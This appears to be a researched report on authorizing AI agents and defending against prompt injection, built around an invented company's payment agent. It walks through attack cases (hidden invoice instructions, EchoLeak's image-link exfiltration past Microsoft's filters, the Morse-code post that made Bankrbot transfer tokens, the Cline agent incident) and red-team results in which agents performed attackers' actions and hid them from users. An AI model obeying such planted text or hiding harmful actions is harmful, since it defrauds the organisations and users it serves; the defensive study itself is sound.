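At 9:00 the agent sends the authorization server the clerk's token and its own. It asks for permission to read Northfield Paper's contract and prepare payments of up to $5,000 to that supplier. The clerk's token can include a "may_act" field that names who may act for the clerk. If that field names only the payment agent, the server can refuse the same request from the company's AI travel agent.

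The payment agent checks the invoice against the contract and starts a sub-agent to fill in the payment order. At 9:04 the payment agent presents its own token and the sub-agent's, and gets a new token for the sub-agent that covers only this payment. It should not hand over its own token, because the sub-agent would then have the $5,000 permission for the rest of the hour.

The sub-agent sends the order to the payment service, which consists of several internal programs, such as a fraud check and a ledger. At its entry point, the service exchanges the sub-agent's token for a transaction token, which describes one transaction as it passes through an organisation's systems. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) requires each program to pass the token on unchanged. The token is signed, so the ledger can detect whether a compromised program has raised the amount to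 $4,900.

| Who uses the token | Acting for | Named as acting | Permitted action | Amount | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Self | Clerk | Prepare payments to any approved supplier | Up to $50,000 each | 5:00 p.m. |
| Payment agent | Clerk | Payment agent | Read Northfield Paper's contract and prepare payments to that supplier | Up to $5,000 each | 10:00 a.m. |
| Sub-agent | Clerk | Sub-agent, with the payment agent as an earlier actor | Prepare one payment for invoice 1187 to a stated account | $3,200 | 9:09 a.m. |
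| Payment service's programs | Clerk | The service's entry point | Process that payment | $3,200 | 9:07 a.m. |

The agent's name can be missing in the last row. A transaction token must identify the user and the program that requested the token, which here is the entry point. The company can name the agent in a custom field, but the draft does not require it.

If the payment then goes to a bank, the transaction token must not be sent with it, because the token is valid only inside the company. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to pass the authority to the bank. The company's authorization server issues a short-lived grant for the bank's server, which checks the grant and issues its own token. One co-author of the specification works at the US National Security Agency, which co-wrote the joint guidance.

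### Authority does not shrink by itself

The invented company's tokens get narrower at each step because the company set them up that way. For token exchange, Jones and colleagues only suggest using scopes and short lifetimes to prevent abuse. Tulshibagwale and colleagues set stricter rules for transaction tokens. The service that issues them must not grant a wider scope than the original token has, and must refuse the request if it cannot determine that scope. But it may let the new token outlast the original.

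The authorization server also has to recognise which of two permissions is narrower. That is easy for $3,200 and $5,000, but whether "write" access includes "read" can depend on the system. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standardised way to compare two arbitrary requests, so the company has to program the comparison for each type of permission.

Even perfectly narrowing each token's permissions would not limit total spending. The payment agent could start 200 sub-agents and obtain a payment token for each, all narrower than its own. The company still needs a daily cap and has to keep the running total outside the tokens.

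Withdrawing authority is hard for a similar reason. A token exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels the clerk's token at 9:05, the sub-agent's token may keep working until 9:09, unless the company has built its own way to pass on the cancellation.

A token can list every earlier actor for information, but a service must base its access decision only on the user, the current actor and the token's other main fields. If the company wanted to reject any payment that an email-reading agent had started, the authorization server would have to apply that rule before issuing the token, because the payment service could not use the list to apply it.

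Some of these mechanisms are still drafts, which may change or be dropped. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, labels many of its finished specifications "Proposed Standard", but developers can build on them despite the name.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 scopes | Broad kinds of access | Finished |
| Token exchange, Jones and colleagues | A new token for another service or actor | Finished, January 2020 |
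| RAR, Lodderstedt and colleagues | Amounts, accounts and other details | Finished, May 2023 |
| Identity chaining, Schwenkschuster and colleagues | Authority that crosses between organisations | Approved, awaiting publication in August 2026 |
| Transaction tokens, Tulshibagwale and colleagues | A signed description of one transaction | Working-group draft, July 2026 |

Two further IETF drafts on agents are proposals by individuals. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding one field for the agent and another for the person or system that started it, which would fill the gap in the last row of the payment example. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to show who acts for whom across different types of token. A broader draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo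 and colleagues, 2026), has got further, since an IETF working group has adopted it and continues it under a new name.

A company can therefore implement the first three rows of the payment example using finished standards, but for the fourth it would have to use a draft or its own design.

### Why check every request?

A policy decision point is the component that approves or refuses requests under an organisation's access rules. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a central one to verify an agent's identity and authorization for each request. They warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer correct.

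Suppose the payment agent starts at 9:00, and at 9:20 the accounts manager freezes payments to a supplier after a suspicious phone call. If the system checked permissions only at 9:00, the agent can still pay the supplier at 9:30. If the system checks each request, the payment tool queries the decision point on whether this sub-agent may pay $3,200 to this account for this clerk, and the decision point denies the payment because of the freeze. In their NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo mention AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification that sets a common format for these queries and responses, so the tool and the decision point can come from different vendors.

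The decision point can also use facts that no single token contains, such as the day's total payments or a recent change to a supplier's bank account. Without such facts, repeated checks add little, because the decision point will keep returning the same result.

The joint guidance does not list the facts to use, and the transaction token draft leaves the final authorization decision to each organisation. Companies therefore have to write the most important rules themselves. As with the agent registry, they also have to decide whether to stop all payments when the decision point is unavailable.

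Some risks arise only from a combination of requests. An agent that opens 40 contracts, each with permission, can produce a table of what every supplier charges, which is more sensitive than any single contract. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. A decision point that evaluates each request separately will miss this risk. To catch it, the decision point needs a record of earlier requests and a rule for how many contracts the agent may open.

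### What just-in-time access adds

With just-in-time access, an agent gets permission for a sensitive action only when it needs it and loses that permission afterwards. The agencies recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact or privileged actions, and want organisations to revoke elevated rights as soon as a sub-task is finished.

Issuing a short-lived token for each payment reduces the time in which a thief could steal a usable one. If the payment agent runs for eight hours and prepares 20 payments, each with a five-minute token, valid payment tokens exist for at most 100 of the 480 minutes. With one-minute tokens, the maximum falls to 20 minutes.

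Short-lived tokens give much less protection when an attacker has misled the agent, because the agent still has its own identity and can request a new token at any time. If the authorization server grants every request, the agent effectively has standing permission. The grant should therefore depend on something the agent cannot change. For example, before issuing a token for a payment, the server could require that the accounting system contain an unpaid invoice for the same amount and supplier, entered by a different program.

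According to Fisher and Galluzzo, just-in-time access is still not used everywhere, even though zero trust designs are increasingly common. Many organisations would have to introduce it for their agents and their staff at the same time.

### Expiring delegations, separated roles and trust scores

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners make three further recommendations about agents' authority, some much easier to put into practice than others.

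Expiring delegations are the easiest to build, because tokens can already contain an expiry time and a list of earlier actors. An assessor can test the control by trying to use a delegation after it has expired. But the agencies give no maximum duration and do not explain what should happen to a half-finished task. Their proposed ban on "unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains" is also unclear. It could mean that an unapproved delegation is acceptable if it has a timer and a record, though they presumably want approval as well.

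An agent that can renew its token without limit can keep its permission indefinitely, even if each token expires after five minutes. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend limiting how often a service replaces a transaction token if each replacement can last longer than the one before, but they don't specify what the limit should be.

The agencies suggest "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" as examples of separated roles but do not define them. In the invented company, the orchestrator could plan the work, the reader could open emails and contracts, and the actuator could prepare payments without seeing any emails. No single agent would then both read an outsider's text and have the power to pay.

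How much this helps depends on what the reader may pass on. If the reader sends the actuator a free-text summary, the summary can contain an attacker's instruction. If it can send only an invoice number, an amount and an account number, the attacker has far fewer ways to influence the actuator, though a misled reader could still send the wrong account number. The agencies ask for strict boundaries and controls on handoffs between agents, but they don't specify what agents should be allowed to pass to each other.

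The advice on trust scores is the least developed. The agencies recommend that organisations give agents a reputation or trust score and lower it after anomalous behaviour. They do not say what counts as anomalous, how far the score should fall, what an agent loses as a result, or how it regains trust, so two companies could follow the advice and treat the same agent in opposite ways.

A score can also mislead. An attacker could let an agent make 500 correct payments before using it for a false one, which might look like the others. At the end of a quarter, a rush of genuine invoices might look anomalous, and the agent could lose its access when the company needs it most. A simple rule, such as suspending an agent after three refused requests in an hour, is probably a better starting point because an assessor can test it. If a company uses scores, a good score should never raise an agent's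 limits.

### A permitted payment to the wrong party

Suppose the invented company has another approved supplier, Northfield Packaging. The clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 1187 from Northfield Paper, and the agent picks the wrong record, either by mistake or because of a misleading sentence in the invoice. It then requests permission to pay Northfield Packaging.

The clerk is allowed to pay that supplier, and the agent is allowed to act for the clerk. The amount is under $5,000, the account matches the one on file, the tokens are fresh, and the daily total is low. The policy decision point approves the $3,200 payment and the log records it accurately, but the money goes to the wrong company.

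RAR doesn't prevent this. The sub-agent's token names an exact amount and account, but the payment agent supplied those details. The token therefore limits the sub-agent to what the payment agent requested, which may not be what the clerk wanted.

DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, a review for the identity software company Duende, gives a similar example, in which an agent with a valid token is about to make a $5,000 wire transfer. DeCock says nothing in current OAuth stops it. This is true if the token permits the transfer, but a token limited to another account or a smaller amount would stop it.

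DeCock describes a proposed remedy called the transaction challenge, which Rosomakho (2026) published in June as a draft, *Txn Challenge*. The payment tool would refuse the agent's first request and return a signed description of the payment. The agent would have to pass this description unchanged to the authorization server, which would send it to the right person or department for approval. If they approved, the server would issue a token for exactly that payment, and the agent would try again.

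Because the payment tool writes the description, a misled agent could not tell the clerk that it was paying Northfield Paper while it sent the money to Northfield Packaging. The clerk could still miss the word "Packaging" in the challenge and approve the wrong payment.

### Permission and intent

The wrong payment illustrates the objection that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another reader of the NIST post applies this objection to whole tasks. An agent may change tools, pass work to another agent or find a new path to the same goal, and each authorization can be valid while the organisation loses track of whether the work still matches what the user originally wanted.

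One possible answer is to have the agent declare its intent, and Booth and colleagues asked how it might do so. A declaration would help a decision point catch an agent that says it is checking an invoice and then tries to delete a contract. It would not help with the Northfield mistake, because the agent would declare that it was paying invoice 1187 and its request would match. Transaction tokens have a field for a transaction's purpose, but the example in the draft is "trade.stocks", which names a kind of action but not the reason for it.

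A better reply is to make each permission narrow enough to leave little room for misuse. SpruceID argues that permissions limited to one task and a short time restrict what an agent can do even if an attacker manipulates its reasoning. It also suggests writing the rules in a formal policy language, so that an organisation can work out in advance everything an agent may do. SpruceID reports no test of how much harm such limits prevent, but the basic argument is sound.

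In the invented company, an agent with standing permission to pay any of 400 approved suppliers could send Northfield Paper's money to any of the 399 others. If the accounting system put Northfield's account number into the token, the agent could pay only Northfield. The company could still pay a false invoice or pay for paper that never arrived. If the agent supplied the account number itself, it could still pay any of the 399 wrong suppliers, even with a short-lived token.

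Narrow permissions bring what an agent may do closer to what the company intends, provided that the details come from a source the agent doesn't control. This works for paying invoices, because the company usually knows whom it owes and how much. It works poorly for a request such as "sort out our dispute with Northfield", because nobody can list the necessary emails, contracts and refunds beforehand. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents differ from earlier language model systems partly in handling underspecified objectives. The more precisely a company specifies a task to limit an agent, the less it needs an agent for that task. For open-ended work, it would be safer to let the agent read and draft freely, but require a separate, narrow permission for each payment or message to an outsider.

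## Why is prompt injection harder to stop than earlier injection attacks?

Unlike a database, a language model cannot keep commands apart from data. Developers therefore have a reliable fix for SQL injection, the best-known earlier attack of this kind, but only partial defences against prompt injection. The software around a model can still limit the damage, and people who work on the problem disagree mainly about how much.

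### A sentence in an invoice

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the AI system. For example, a warehouse worker at the invented company might tell the payment agent to ignore its rules and show a confidential contract. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the system will read later, and needs no access to the system. Google (2025) gives emails, documents and calendar invites as examples.

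Suppose a criminal emails the company an invoice for $3,200 that looks mostly normal but includes a sentence telling any AI model that processes it that this supplier needs no contract check. The criminal can use white text on a white background so that staff don't notice the sentence. The scaffolding adds the whole invoice to the text it gives the model, below the company's instruction to check each invoice against the contract. The model has two conflicting statements about the check and no reliable way to tell which one the company authorized. If it follows the criminal's statement, it skips the contract check and requests a payment order.

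A clerk who noticed the same sentence would know that a supplier has no authority over the company's rules. The agent may usually get this right too, but the criminal can send many invoices and needs only one to work.

### How developers fixed SQL injection

Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to many databases. Suppose the company has a website where suppliers can enter an invoice number to see whether it has been paid. A careless programmer builds the database command by pasting the supplier's input into it. If a criminal enters a fragment of SQL instead of a number, the database receives a single string, with nothing marking which part the programmer wrote, and runs all of it. The criminal might get a list of every supplier's invoices, or change the bank accounts on file.

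CISA and the FBI recommend parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert*. Programmers can also strip dangerous characters from the input, but the agencies consider this brittle and often easy to bypass. With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the invoice number separately. The database treats whatever arrives in the blank as a value to look up. If the criminal types SQL, the database searches for an invoice with that text as its number and finds none. The programmer doesn't have to predict what an attacker might type, and a reviewer can confirm the protection by reading the code.

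The fix for SQL injection works, but not everyone uses it. CISA (2024) and the FBI issued their alert after attackers exploited SQL injection flaws in a file transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third the year before. The attack persists although a complete technical solution has been known for about two decades, and prompt injection does not yet have such a solution.

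### The British agency's argument

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He warns that security professionals who know SQL injection well often assume that prompt injection works the same way and choose the wrong defences.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank in a parameterised query. It predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, handling the company's instructions and the criminal's invoice in the same way. Developers can label the invoice as data, or train the model to give priority to the company's instructions. David C describes such methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks one. These methods make an attack less likely to succeed,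 but an attacker can keep rewording the sentence.

He concludes that developers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making a service check whom a program is acting for, but he thinks they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack on a language model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

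This is a well-reasoned prediction about current models, but it doesn't rule out designing a model with a real boundary. Even then, part of the problem would probably remain, because the company wants the invoice to influence what the agent does. Many genuine invoices contain instructions from an outsider, such as "Please pay the balance into the account below by Friday." Unlike a database, which never has to act on a request inside an invoice number, the agent has to decide which of an outsider's requests the company would want it to follow, and an attacker can try to sway that decision.

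Companies that build language models largely agree that prompt injection is still an open problem. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several of them, called it "a currently unsolved weakness" in its March 2026 response to NIST. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". These companies have a commercial interest in saying the opposite, so their admission is more credible. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, also called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

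### Can the surrounding software supply the boundary?

The counter-view is that the boundary can be outside the model. The payment tool is an ordinary program, and the model can only send it requests. The tool can reject any bank account that isn't in the supplier file, and like a parameterised query, that rule works whatever an attacker writes in an invoice.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse* makes this case for agents that handle money. The model may suggest a transfer, but separate code should decide whether to allow that recipient, amount and time. David C also recommends fixed safeguards outside the model, and cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH as one of the first major publications on the approach. So the two sides mostly agree on what to build, but disagree on whether it counts as a solution.

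David C takes a simple rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. This rule would completely stop the attack in the criminal's invoice. A supplier can't open the company's contracts or prepare its payments, so the payment agent couldn't either once it had opened a supplier's email. But the agent's whole job is to do those things, so the company would need separate reader and actuator agents, with no free text passing between them.

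An outer boundary also can't protect a judgement that the company has left to the model. Suppose an approved supplier bills for paper it never delivered and hides a sentence in the invoice saying that the warehouse has confirmed the delivery. Like the mistaken payment to Northfield Packaging, this payment would pass the payment tool's checks. The company could replace this judgement with a fixed rule too, by requiring a delivery record from another system. Each such rule makes the agent safer, but the company has to think of it first. The British agency is therefore right except about actions that a company can define precisely, where the counter-view holds.

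### Why agents raise the stakes

A chatbot that follows a planted instruction usually gives a bad answer. For an agent, David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. Similarly, NIST's January 2026 *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* lists indirect prompt injection among the distinct risks of connecting a model's output to working software.

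The most dangerous agents can access private data, read untrusted content, and take actions or send data out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agent systems are attractive targets because they often hold users' prompts, company documents and the keys to other services. Emails and web searches expose agents to text that anyone could have written. In one of the agencies' examples, a phishing email causes an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware.

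Removing any one of the three greatly reduces the risk. Outsiders can't plant instructions in an agent that reads only text from trusted staff. An agent that reads strangers' emails but can't open anything confidential has little to leak. If an agent can neither act nor send anything out, an attacker can mislead its user but can't steal data through it. The payment agent has all three, because it reads outsiders' invoices, has access to contracts, and prepares payments.

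The route by which data can leave is the easiest of these to miss. Even if the payment agent can't send email, it could be misled into putting a competitor's prices in a payment order's reference field, which the recipient can usually read.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a user's emails and files. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, involved an overlooked exit of this kind. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how it worked.

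An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like a normal business request. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material. It followed the instructions and put some of that material into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically contacted the address to load an image, which sent the data to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even open the email.

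Copilot had no tool for sending email, and Microsoft's safeguards included a filter for prompt injection, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the software could load images. The researchers got past all of them. The prompt injection filter had to recognise a malicious request in ordinary English. The other two were conventional software, and they failed because of gaps that Microsoft could close. This gives the counter-view some support, but it also shows that a boundary outside the model works only if it is implemented well.

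Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on June 11, and found no evidence that criminals had used it. Reddy and Gujral call the attack the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to extract data from an AI product in commercial use, but it was a demonstration by researchers, and no customer is known to have lost data. Copilot only searched and answered in this attack, so it would probably fall outside NIST's definition of an agent.

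### Attacks on deployed agents in 2026

A clear 2026 example involves Bankrbot, an AI bot that transfers cryptocurrency in response to written requests, including public posts on the social network X. It automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. On May 4, according to CryptoSlate, somebody posted a message in Morse code to Grok, which decoded it in a public reply. The decoded text was a request for Bankrbot to send tokens to the attacker. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and transferred 3 billion tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000.

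Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had since come back. The developer also said that an earlier version of the bot had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, to prevent this kind of attack, but that the rule was left out when the bot was rewritten. CryptoSlate couldn't examine the original post because it had been deleted, so the wording of the attack is uncertain, though the transfer and the missing rule are much better established. That rule, a line of ordinary code, would have prevented the loss, and a limit on the size of transfers might have done so too.

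A case at Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, did less harm but is harder to interpret. In December 2025 the company set up an agent to sort the problem reports that users post on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anyone could post a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on. The agent had only read access to Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with a process that held the keys for publishing new versions. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an attacker could have used a planted instruction to get from the agent to that process.

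Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, but Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on February 9. Cline then removed the agent within 30 minutes, but when it tried to cancel the exposed keys, it deleted the wrong one. On February 17 someone used the exposed key it had missed to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Cline found no malicious code or theft of user data.

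The unauthorised release certainly happened, and prompt injection probably played a role in it. Cline describes how the attack could have worked but does not confirm that it happened that way, and according to the AI Incident Database, the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists test reports that an attacker's account had opened and closed by January 31, which suggests that somebody was testing the flaw before Khan published it.

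Individual cases don't show how common such attacks are. Google looked for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. It searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the results, and checked the rest by hand. Most of the results were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, or requests for AI systems to stay away. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete files, mostly in crude ways. The number of malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no total.

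Later reports suggest more serious intent. In July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Google's scan may also have missed the places where attacks on agents are most likely to benefit the attacker. It left out most social media, where the attack on Bankrbot took place, and it used an archive of public web pages, which contains no private email or invoices.

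## Which defences against prompt injection are recommended, and how well do they work?

The official advice on prompt injection covers four layers of defence: training models to rank instructions by priority, filtering what an agent reads, designing the system so that text from outsiders cannot determine the agent's actions, and isolating the agent to limit the damage. Training and filtering stop many crude attacks, but attackers who adapt to them still get through. A strict design can rule out some attacks completely, but the agent then finishes fewer tasks. The joint guidance from the six agencies includes all four layers but sets no minimum standard of performance for any of them.

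### What each layer does

For the training layer, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a clear "instruction hierarchy", an order of priority among the texts a model receives. In the invented company, its own instructions would rank first, the clerk's request second and an invoice last. A developer can train a model on examples in which a low-ranking text contradicts a high-ranking one, and reward it for following the high-ranking one. A company that rents its model can't do this training, but it can mark where each invoice begins and ends and choose a model that resists attacks well.

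A filter is a separate program that inspects text before it reaches the model. Some filters block a suspicious document, and others try to remove any injected instructions and keep the rest. The agencies want filters on all of an agent's inputs. They also want organisations to check tool responses, which can contain an attacker's text just as an email can. They suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. They claim only that strong input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

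At the design stage, the agencies recommend using separate agents for different functions and explicit control flows, which fix in advance the steps an agent may take. These measures don't depend on recognising an attack. For example, if the part of the system that reads invoices can't start payments, malicious instructions in an invoice can't make it start one.

Isolation is meant to limit the damage after an attack has worked. The agencies recommend dividing systems into segments, keeping high-risk agents apart from others, and denying agents write access to logs. The hypothetical company could run its invoice reader in a container with no internet connection and no route to the payroll files. Cline's agent lacked this separation. Narrow permissions and human approval also limit the damage.

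### The US government's hijacking tests

In January 2025, NIST published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests by staff at CAISI, the US government's AI centre. They tested agents that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted hijacking. They used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated workplaces, including an office and a bank, built by researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and comes across a document with a planted instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

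The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with specialists from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces, which the team had not used during development.

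The agent was the same in both tests, so the 11% mostly reflected how well known the old attacks were. A company that tested its agent only with published attacks would have badly underestimated the danger.

CAISI also tested five malicious tasks separately, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to downloading and running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others. When the team tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, the average after 25 attempts would be almost 100%. Some attacks therefore probably fail nearly every time, however often an attacker repeats them. A company should test the actions it fears most individually, because the average can be low even when the success rate for the worst of them is high.

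These tests covered one model, which is now old, with no extra defences around it.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting forbidden content out of a model. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, machine learning and a contest with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

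*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including some of the earlier 12, against an attacker that had much less help. The attacker did not know which defence was in use and could see only whether an attack had worked. It had six rounds to improve each attack, with an AI model writing the new versions.

The table compares success rates for known attacks and adaptive ones. The figures from Ma and colleagues are for agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model.

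| Defence | How it works | Known attacks | Adaptive attacks | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell what to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
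| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Removes instructions from text | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| ProtectAI | Filters out suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent to planned actions, partly with a model as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |

PIGuard did much worse in the earlier study, where attackers succeeded 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues let their attacker see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. This probably explains part of the difference, but the two studies also used different models. A filter's test result therefore means little unless the tester also describes what the attacker knew.

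Filters also block useful text. In tests by Ma and colleagues, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer harmless tasks when PIGuard or ProtectAI was used. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers. This matters because most of the planted instructions in Google's scan of the web were pranks or crude attempts. But combining several filters did not stop the adaptive attacks. Using a second agent as a checker, as the agencies suggest, probably has the same weakness, because an attacker can try to mislead the checker too.

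The success rate of attacks also depends on how the user words the task. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, and 54% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document listed. When an agent takes its tasks from a document, an attacker's text can look like one more task, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions has little to detect. Most of the payment agent's tasks are worded like "Pay the bill in this file", which falls between these two cases because the user chooses the action but the file supplies the amount and the payee.

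### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with support from AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 leading models, and that 8,648 succeeded. Some of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were tested, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

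In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more. Switching to a more resistant model could therefore be a cheap and effective defence for the invented company, which can't train its own.

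The headline rates count only harmful actions that the agent hid. When actions it failed to hide are included, the most resistant models carried out the attacker's action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16%. These higher figures are more relevant to the payment agent, because a false payment loses the company money whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A criminal who emails a malicious invoice usually has neither piece of information. But the rates are averages that include beginners and abandoned drafts, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an expert with the same information would do better than the average.

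Successful attacks increased roughly in line with attempts for every model, so participants did not run out of ideas that worked. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help organisations choose a model. They can also help testers, who should include attacks that have worked on the strongest models.

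Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It is also running a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on the agent software that companies use. Its results should be more informative about deployed agents than those from the simulated scenarios.

### What the newest system cards report

AI developers publish a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, with most major models. Early in 2026, VentureBeat found that the prompt injection results in these cards were hard to compare. Anthropic gave attack success rates for four kinds of agent. OpenAI gave benchmark scores but did not show how attack success rates changed over repeated attempts. Google reported improvements over its earlier models but gave no absolute rates.

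Later cards report clear progress. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, and later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of this kind. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. These statements compare models, but a company also needs to know how often attacks succeed, since even the best model may fail too often for its purposes.

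Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, in tests with 200 attempts per scenario. How much this roughly fivefold reduction protects a company depends on how many times an attacker can try.

### What can a test without failures prove?

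Suppose the invented company tests its agent with 300 malicious invoices and none of them works. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of 300 failed attacks in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%. With 95% confidence, then, the company can rule out only rates above about 1%. (A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of trials.)

An attack success rate of 1% is high for an agent that anyone can email. If a criminal sends 200 messages and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. So an agent could pass every test and still be very likely to fail within a week. To keep the chance below 5% over 200 messages, the company would need a rate of at most about 0.026%. To show that, it would need around 11,700 trials without a successful attack.

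If the Fable 5 figures are rates for single attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time against Opus 4.8 and about 56% of the time against Fable 5.

Independence is a strong assumption here. If the company's 300 invoices are slight variations on ten sentences, they provide much less information than 300 different attacks. Correlation can also help the defender, because a criminal who sends the same failed sentence 200 times may never succeed, as CAISI's repeated attempts suggest.

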